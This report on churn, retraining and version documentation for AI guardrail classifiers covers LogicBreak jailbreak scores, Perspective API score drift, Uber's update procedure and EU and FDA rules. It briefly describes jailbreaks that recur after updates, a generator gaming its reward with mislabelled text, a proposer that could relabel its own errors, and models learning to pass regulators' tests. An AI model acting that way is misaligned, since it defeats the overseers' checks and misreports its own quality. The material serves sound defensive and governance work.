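The update corrects 3% of the verdicts and breaks 2%, so accuracy rises by one point and churn is 5%. On a million inputs, 50,000 verdicts change and 20,000 of them are new mistakes. A one-point rise in accuracy doesn't determine churn, which could be as low as 1% if the update breaks nothing, or as high as 9% if the two versions share no mistakes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which accuracy rises from 90% to 91% and churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

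Users notice negative flips when a harmless question that went through last week is blocked, and attackers notice them when an old jailbreak starts working again. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the same idea to robustness, where an update can make a classifier vulnerable to input perturbations that the old version resisted.

The five fine-tunes of Llama-Guard-3 caused few negative flips. On 1,290 items unrelated to the episode, each fine-tune made 4 to 8 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 3 to 8 wrong ones, so churn was at most 1.2%. They used a small add-on and 480 items. A model that starts again from its base could change more.

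Retraining changes some predictions even without new data. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses "churn" for any change in predictions after retraining with a minor change or none at all. A team that wants to know what its new examples did should retrain the old version on the old data and measure the churn between the two copies. If that churn is 4%, an update with 5% churn has changed little beyond what retraining changes anyway.

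The extra copy can also help predict which verdicts later retraining will flip. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained a second model on a resampled version of the data and used its disagreements with the first to make this prediction. This worked better than using the first model's own uncertainty on all eight datasets. Most of the evidence comes from chemistry, but a moderation team could try the same method to decide which verdicts people should review. Otherwise, the team may have to label a large share of the changed verdicts to find out which version is better. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) gives this extra labeling as a reason to limit churn.

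Engineers can also train the new version to agree with the old one. Yan and colleagues do this with focal distillation, which gives the most weight to agreement on inputs that the old version classified correctly. A safety classifier trained to imitate the old version on every input would also preserve the mistakes that retraining was meant to correct. Codistillation trains two copies at once, each learning from the other's predictions. It reduced churn by 35% in the 2018 experiments, which used advertising data. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, keep both the old and the new version and combine their predictions, so both models must run on every input.

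Two versions can give different verdicts on many inputs without either being better overall. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, standard image networks trained with different seeds vary noticeably in accuracy on a particular test set but hardly at all on the wider population of images that the set represents. A team that trains five versions and releases the one with the highest test score may mostly be choosing the one that happened to do well on that test set. The choice still affects people whose inputs get different verdicts from different versions.

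### A score that moved without a targeted round

Ming and colleagues tested every version of Sangfor's guardrail on LogicBreak, a published attack that hides harmful requests in logical and mathematical symbols. None of the first five rounds targeted this technique, yet the F1 score went up and down. The table converts each score into the number of prompts caught out of 500 harmful ones.

| Latest round | F1 on LogicBreak | Prompts caught | Corrected with reinforcement learning |
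|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 71.47 | 278 | No |
| Classical Chinese | 78.20 | 321 | Yes |
| False territorial claims | 70.80 | 274 | No |
| Dangerous safety advice | 74.69 | 298 | No |
| Help with gambling | 74.21 | 295 | No |
| Role-play | 77.30 | 315 | Yes |

The prompts were the same every time, so the second round alone must have caused at least 47 negative flips. There are several possible explanations:

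- The new data may have had side effects. Requests in classical Chinese and in symbols both hide a familiar harm in an unusual form, so training on one could help with the other. Adding thousands of plainly worded territorial claims could then have weakened that effect.
- The differences may be seed noise. A new training run would have produced different scores even on the same data.
- The corrective stage may have made the guardrail block more, because it penalises missed harm most heavily. The two versions that went through it have the two highest scores, and a test without harmless prompts can't detect over-blocking.

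The third explanation has some indirect support. In the role-play round, the corrective stage lowered F1 on Sangfor's own test of requests in symbols from 73.19 to 68.67. That test includes harmless prompts, so more over-blocking could explain the drop. But Ming and colleagues don't report the false positive rate for this test, and missing more harmful requests would also lower F1.

The published results can't separate these explanations, because the data, the random choices and sometimes the corrective stage all changed from one version to the next. Ming and colleagues report neither repeated runs with different seeds nor standard deviations. The spread in Sandoval and Topcu's experiment offers only a rough comparison. If seeds alone gave a standard deviation of 1.9 points in recall, two single runs would differ by less than about 5.3 points 95% of the time. The drop from 321 to 274 prompts,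 or 9.4 points, would then be too large to be seed noise, while all the later changes would be small enough. But the guardrail had not trained on this kind of attack, and its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts may vary much more between seeds.

Repeating the training would largely settle whether the ups and downs come from variation between training runs. Five versions in the table followed a round of retraining. Training each of them five times on its original data would take about 150 hours on Sangfor's eight processors, plus the time for the corrective stages. If the five copies of one version differed as much as the versions do, variation between runs would be enough to explain the ups and downs. This possibility casts little doubt on the gain from the round that did target symbols, which was more than twice as large as any of these changes.

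### How each version affects the next one's training data

A whole retraining loop is harder to repeat than a single training run, because each version of the classifier influences which failures the team collects for the next. The result is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events as well as the final conditions.

Suppose a team runs the same round twice and gets versions A and B, which have the same overall accuracy. By chance, A catches 35% of prompts about a new kind of scam and B catches 70%. Over the next two weeks, the guardrail receives 60 such prompts, of which A would miss 39 and B would miss 18. If the team starts a new round once it has found 30 missed prompts on one topic, it would train A's successor on thousands of examples of the scam, but not B's. B's successor could then fall behind A's, even though B was better at first, and the two loops would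 also have different training data from then on.

SESG's training data similarly depends on the deployed guardrail. Each round begins with harmful prompts that the guardrail let through, and its verdicts determine which generated examples stay in the training set. Training each version from the base model discards the old weights, but earlier guardrails still influence later versions because all the selected examples stay in the data.

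A lucky test result can also make later rounds harder to pass. In Sandoval and Topcu's sequences of consecutive repairs, each new version's recall at the gate may be at most 5 points below the recall measured for the last accepted version. The gate has 47 harmful items, and a version with a true recall of 79.2% has about a one in five chance of catching 40 or more. If it catches 40, its measured recall is 85.1%, so the next version needs 80.1%, or 38 of the 47 items. An equally good successor would then pass only about 47% of the time, compared with 74% under the original limit.

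The outcome for the same threat varied across those sequences. In one, fraud was the second campaign, and the loop repaired the probes with 600 labels. In another, fraud came third, and the loop stopped after 1,500 labels without repairing them. In another, it came fifth and never set off the alarm. The researchers ran each sequence once and changed the seed along with the order, so the order may not explain all of the difference. However, the loop repaired the probes in all ten separate fraud runs that started from a fresh system, which suggests that the earlier campaigns mattered.

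To compare two loops fairly, a team would have to run each one in full several times on the same recorded traffic. Dated collections like the ten months of prompts used by Piet and colleagues make this possible. But the recorded attackers were responding to the defences of the time. In live use, attackers would try new wording against whichever version was running, so two loops that started out the same would soon receive different attacks as well.

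## Versioning and documenting a classifier that keeps changing

Anyone comparing two versions of a classifier has to know which version produced each verdict. The Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. For years, Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so researchers who used it to measure toxic language could not tell which version had scored their texts. They also could not request an older version.

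### Toxicity scores that changed after publication

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts, starting with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and check whether it continues them with toxic text. The collection's creators had scored everything with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number above 0.5, the usual cutoff for toxic text, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% reduction, but their counts give 46%.

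Many of the new scores look like corrections. The old version had given 0.87 to the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.84 to one about arthropods. The newer version gave them 0.01 and 0.11. Another 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and some of the largest increases were for compound swear words that the old version had missed. Jigsaw had probably improved the classifier, but the change made it unfair to compare old scores with new ones.

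This affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models, partly by how often they wrote toxic text. HELM's maintainers scored each model's output when they added the model and did not rescore it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything in April 2023, the share of output rated toxic changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places with no change in its score. The ranking was fragile because the models' scores were so close, but these changes appeared when HELM was only about six months old.

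Research on making language models less toxic had a similar problem. When UDDIA's developers introduced the method in late 2022, they compared its scores with older scores for competing methods, copied from a 2021 paper. One of these scores is the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged across prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts, UDDIA's result on this measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' scores changed too, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than its developers had reported. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

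They recommend that researchers always rescore old texts together with new ones, but this will soon be impossible with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare other classifiers with it after the shutdown. The archive can't score new text, so they also ask Jigsaw to release the models and its labelling guidelines.

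### Thresholds for a rented classifier

Companies that use a hosted classifier have the same problem as these researchers, and they must also maintain their score thresholds. In the guide to its free moderation service, OpenAI writes that it plans to upgrade the model continuously and that customers' rules based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide's examples request the model as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can refer to a different model after an upgrade.

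Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering a single name for a model that may change. However, OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also refers to a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Recording the dated name is better than recording "latest", though customers still have to trust OpenAI not to change or withdraw that version.

Even an announced upgrade can make a threshold useless. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explained that the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect how likely a text was to belong to a category, so a score of 0.7 could mean something different from before. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a developer posting as adharbertwork reported that the old model had flagged about 10 items a day and the new one about 1,000, out of a few thousand, even with custom thresholds.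 This is one unverified complaint, but it is a good reason to test a threshold before switching models.

A customer can detect unannounced changes by regularly rescoring a control set, which is a fixed set of texts. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks like HELM, whose maintainers would rescore the control set each time they added a model, and rescore everything if the results had changed. A company could send the same 2,000 texts to its rented classifier every night. If 40 verdicts change overnight, the provider has probably replaced the model, and the company should check its threshold. The set should include many texts that score close to the threshold, because their verdicts are usually the first to change.

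### What to store for each version

A team that trains its own classifier can number every version, but it can't tell from the number why behaviour changed. Suppose a bank's guardrail starts blocking harmless questions about loans after an update. To find the cause, the engineers need to know what went into the new version, and they may want to rebuild it without the part they suspect. They can record this information in a manifest, a file that lists everything used to make a version. The invented example below is for version 14 of the bank's guardrail.

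| Item | Entry for version 14 |
|---|---|
| Parent weights | Base model, 2 billion parameters, checksum 9f3a… |
| Version replaced | Version 13, checksum 41c7… |
| Training data | 212,400 examples: 209,000 from version 13 and 3,400 new |
| Source of new examples | 41 confirmed failure cases and 3,359 generated from them |
| Guardrail at collection | Version 13, blocking threshold 0.62 |
| Policy | Fraud policy, fifth edition, with instructions to labellers |
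| Human labels | Reviewers R3 and R8, 27 and 28 August |
| Generator | Model name and date, prompt file 22, all 4,100 outputs stored |
| Judge | Model name and date, prompt file 9, 741 outputs rejected |
| Code and hardware | Code revision b82e…, software versions, eight processors |
| Seeds | 17 for data order, 18 for sampling |
| New threshold | 0.58, set on 10,000 harmless prompts to block 1% |
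| Gate results | Missed 6 of 200 new scams and blocked 52 of 5,000 ordinary prompts |
| Approval | Proposed by engineer E2, approved by reviewer R5 |

A checksum is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so engineers can use it to confirm that they have the right weights or data.

The manifest covers the whole version, but each training example also needs a record of where it came from, who or what labelled it, and when. For a generated example, this includes the failure case it was generated from. If one of the bank's 41 failure cases turns out to be mislabelled, about 80 examples generated from it are probably mislabelled too, and the engineers can find them only if they stored that link. The same record helps them remove examples that came from a contaminated source.

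Teams can easily forget to store the threshold in force when they collected the data. If the bank lowered its threshold from 0.62 to 0.50 in mid-August, the guardrail would block more prompts from then on, even if customers kept sending the same ones. Somebody reading the data a year later could mistake the increase for a wave of attacks. Where the monitor is a separate model, as in a car, the team needs to record its version as well as the classifier's.

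A classifier's published policy can differ from the instructions given to its labellers. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that under its labelling instructions, either condition was enough. Jigsaw therefore trained Perspective on a broader definition of toxicity than the one it published. It also didn't document who the labellers were. Perspective scored an abusive word 0.10 in Hindi and the same insult 0.97 in English, but researchers can't trace the difference to the labellers, the instructions or the choice of texts.

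Documentation should also cover small technical limits. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. A study of long comments could have missed every insult after the first paragraph or so.

Recording which model judged what is also useful. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who used Perspective's scores as training labels for new models and then used Perspective to evaluate those models. A new model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score well by repeating them. The same can happen in a retraining loop if one judge labels both the training examples and the release gate's test set. High scores would then partly measure agreement with the judge. Naming the judge for both sets makes this easy to notice.

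Tests change as well as classifiers, so they need their own version numbers. Contributors to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that breaks comparison with earlier results, and they record the date and what they changed.

### Why a recipe is not enough

If a team saves space by storing only the generator's name and prompt, running the generator again would produce different examples. After a few years, the team may not be able to run it at all, because companies retire the models they offer online. Ming and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 to write SESG's training examples, and OpenAI alone decides how long customers can use GPT-5.

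The HELM study shows the value of stored outputs. OpenAI has since retired text-curie-001, so nobody can generate new text with it. But HELM's maintainers had published the model's outputs, and anyone can still score them with any classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues write that their research would have been impossible without such releases.

Some methods of generating test data remain reproducible. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guardrail at the ride-hailing company Uber and a test set built for it. Of the 2,076 messages the researchers put together for four imaginary assistants, 582 come from fixed templates with slots for names, cities and sums of money. They used templates for the attacks partly because their chosen language model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused to write them. Anyone with the templates can produce exactly the same messages in ten years. Another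 972 messages came from Claude and can be reliably reproduced only from the saved text.

Text takes up little storage. If each of the 4,000 examples in one of SESG's rounds takes up 2 kilobytes, a round adds 8 megabytes. Sangfor's guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up about 3.4 gigabytes, so 26 versions a year would fit on an ordinary laptop. The team should keep the weights even if it has stored all the ingredients, because randomness in training may make a rebuilt version behave slightly differently. An investigator needs the weights to test what was running on a certain day, and the ingredients to find out why it behaved as it did.

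### Privacy, dangerous examples and trade secrets

A complete archive would contain messages that users never expected a company to keep. In the EU, people can often require a company to erase their personal data. Suppose one of the bank's 41 failure cases is a message in which a customer describes her debts, and she asks the bank to delete it. The bank has to remove the message and search the 80 or so generated examples for her details. After that, it can't rebuild version 14 exactly. The manifest should record how many examples the bank removed and when, so nobody later mistakes the gap for an error.

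The old weights may also retain traces of the message. A team that trains every version from the base model can leave the message out of the next training round, but it still has to decide whether to keep version 14 in its archive. An auditor would want the bank to keep that version, but the customer might not.

Uber reduces this problem by storing less. According to Pal and colleagues, its routine monitoring records contain identifiers and totals instead of messages. Staff keep only a sample of the messages, limit who can read them, and delete them after a fixed period. If that period were 90 days, the company could not rebuild a year-old version from its original failure cases. A team could instead keep generated examples that contain no customer's details and delete the messages behind them. It could still retrain the classifier but could not check how well the generated examples matched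 the real messages.

When Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores, they published record identifiers and scores without the texts. Anyone who wants the texts has to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts are no longer available. The archive is therefore less complete, but it doesn't republish posts that people have deleted. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this tension between completeness and privacy will grow if classifiers improve, because a classifier that considers who is speaking, to whom, and what they said before needs more personal data.

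A store of failure cases is also a collection of attacks that worked. Retraining may protect a team's own guardrail against these jailbreaks, but they may still get past other companies' guardrails. Publishing test examples carries another risk, because other developers may train on them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of robustness.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. SESG creates new attacks by rewriting requests from a pool of over 100,000 labelled examples. Sangfor owns this pool, and a competitor could use it to build a rival product. Ming and colleagues have instead released nine test sets for the six threats they describe. Other researchers can use these to compare guardrails, but not to repeat Sangfor's training.

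Sandoval and Topcu could release more because they used public data. They published their code, the results for every seed, and a label map, a file that gives GPT-5-Nano's label for each item without the item's text. A script downloads the original datasets and combines them with the labels to rebuild both evaluation sets. Other researchers can therefore use the same labels without paying for them again or relying on GPT-5-Nano to reproduce them. The method works only as long as the original datasets stay online.

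A company that can't publish its manifest could publish the manifest's checksum on the day it releases a version. An auditor who later reads the manifest in confidence can then confirm that nobody has changed it since, though not that its entries were true. Hartmann and colleagues propose a public custodian for tools that their owners abandon. They point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down.

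### Who proposes a change and who approves it

Good records help people find a bad update afterwards, but somebody still has to stop it from going out. Uber's procedure for this is unusually detailed. Its guardrail decides whether a message fits the job of the assistant that receives it, so that a ride-booking assistant, for example, doesn't give medical advice. A general language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes the decision by comparing the message with written lists of what the assistant may and may not do. Engineers update the guardrail mainly by editing these lists, and they leave the model's weights alone. Pal and colleagues describe an update as follows:

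1. The team divides past examples into one pool for finding mistakes and others for testing. Variants of the same attack always go into the same pool, so that the tests don't contain near-copies of examples the team has already studied.
2. A separate component, the proposer, groups the mistakes and drafts changes to a copy of the lists. It cannot change labels, approve its own draft or touch the lists in use.
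3. The draft has to reach fixed thresholds on three test sets: clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of real traffic.
4. An independent human reviewer approves or rejects it.
5. The new lists first run in shadow mode, judging a sample of real traffic without affecting users. They then take effect for a limited share of traffic, and finally for all of it. If something goes wrong, the team restores the previous lists.

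The separation matters because a proposer that controlled the labels could raise its score by relabelling its mistakes as correct, much as Apple's generator earned rewards by writing text that didn't match its label. SESG has less protection here. Sangfor's staff confirm each threat at the start of a round, but a version that passes the release gate goes into production without anyone approving it, so a fault the gate can't detect reaches customers.

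Pal and colleagues don't test whether the separation has ever stopped a bad update. They report that one revision of the list of permitted requests raised accuracy on their test set from 93.2% to 95.9%. They used mistakes from that same test set to guide the revision, which inflates the result, but they also checked the gain on held-out data. The company reports that the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages in production and wrongly allows fewer than 2%.

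Written lists are easy to document because a reviewer can read exactly what changed between two versions. Engineers can also restore an old version by loading a small text file, provided they also keep the model that uses it. Hartmann and colleagues complain that developers usually version such instructions no more carefully than they version models, and Uber's frozen copies address that problem well. The approach fails when the model can't interpret a message well enough to apply the lists, and then somebody has to retrain or replace the model. The same five steps would work for a retrained model, with new weights in place of new lists.

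### When an outside evaluation stops applying

Outside evaluators can test only the version they receive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that government institutes and other evaluators test a model, write a report, and assume that users will get the same model. That assumption holds as long as the developer freezes the weights. If the model learns from every conversation, the version in use after six months may behave quite differently from the one they tested.

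The essay describes a coding assistant that refuses suspicious requests. Some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. A retraining loop that learns from complaints about over-blocking could drift the same way, because customers complain about harmless messages that a guardrail blocked but rarely report harmful ones that it allowed.

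The essay is about large models that learn continuously, which its author considers a fairly distant prospect for the most advanced systems. A retraining loop changes the classifier in separate steps, so by the essay's reasoning an evaluation remains valid until the next update. But if a team retrains every week and an evaluation takes six weeks, the evaluators' report describes a version that is already six updates old. If the evaluators tested the guardrail and the chatbot together, updating the guardrail also changes the system they tested, even if the chatbot stays the same.

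The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses and describes none of them as fully developed.

- Drift bounds would require the system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation if it went further. For a guardrail, the distance could be the share of verdicts that differ on a fixed set of prompts. A limit of 3%, say, could still hide a large change if all the differences were in one language, so each language and type of harm needs its own limit.
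- Update logs would record what the system learned and when. A series of manifests does this for a retraining loop.
- Compartmentalisation would separate the parts responsible for safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Uber's fixed model and editable lists are a partial example, but changing the lists changes the verdicts, so evaluators would still need to test the combination.
- Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring by regulators. Regulators would have to keep their test prompts secret, because a system that trained on them could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

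Sandoval and Topcu suggest that a company commit to a minimum level of adherence, which is the share of final verdicts that agree with its written policy, instead of certifying one version of its classifier. This suits a changing classifier better because the claim can remain true through any number of updates, and the company monitors whether it does. But they measure adherence against a language model's reading of the policy, and they acknowledge that their alarm can miss a decline that doesn't change how often the probes flag verdicts as doubtful. An outside evaluator would therefore still need to label a random sample from time to time.

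### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI systems that change after release. They apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, either because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or border control, or because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

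| Provision | Requirement | Consequence for a retraining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Log verdicts together with the version that gave them |
| Article 15(4) | Systems that continue to learn must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs | Control for self-labelling and for training only on rejected inputs |
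| Article 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment | Describe planned retraining before the first assessment |
| Annex IV | Technical documentation covers data provenance, labelling, test reports and changes over time | Keep manifests and signed gate results |

A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before its provider may sell it or put it into use. Repeating the assessment every two weeks would make frequent retraining impractical. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to a system that "continues to learn" if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify whether this phrase covers a system that is retrained offline and then replaced. The answer matters less for this exemption than for Article 15(4), because the Act's general definition of a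 substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw in the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. With the device, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes and how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

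For example, a plan might cover a model that rejects blurred X-rays before a diagnostic program reads them. The plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the model every three months on wrongly rejected images, as long as it still catches at least 95% of unusable images in a fixed test. The plan would not cover extending the model to a new type of scan. SESG would be hard to fit into such a plan because its purpose is to learn threats that nobody could have described in advance. A plan could specify the procedure and tests for updating SESG, but it could hardly specify the content of each update.

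Most of the classifiers discussed so far fall outside these rules because moderating a chatbot's conversations is not one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. A guardrail can still come under them as part of a larger system, for instance if it screens a hiring assistant's messages. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, and a guardrail may be one of the measures they document.

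Image classifiers in cars and drones affect safety, but the EU regulates them through its vehicle and aviation laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to them directly, although the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish reports on their automated moderation at least once a year, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms don't have to say which version of a classifier the error rate belongs to. Hartmann and colleagues observe that such laws assume somebody can measure harmful content. None of these laws would have required Jigsaw to number Perspective's versions or keep the old ones.
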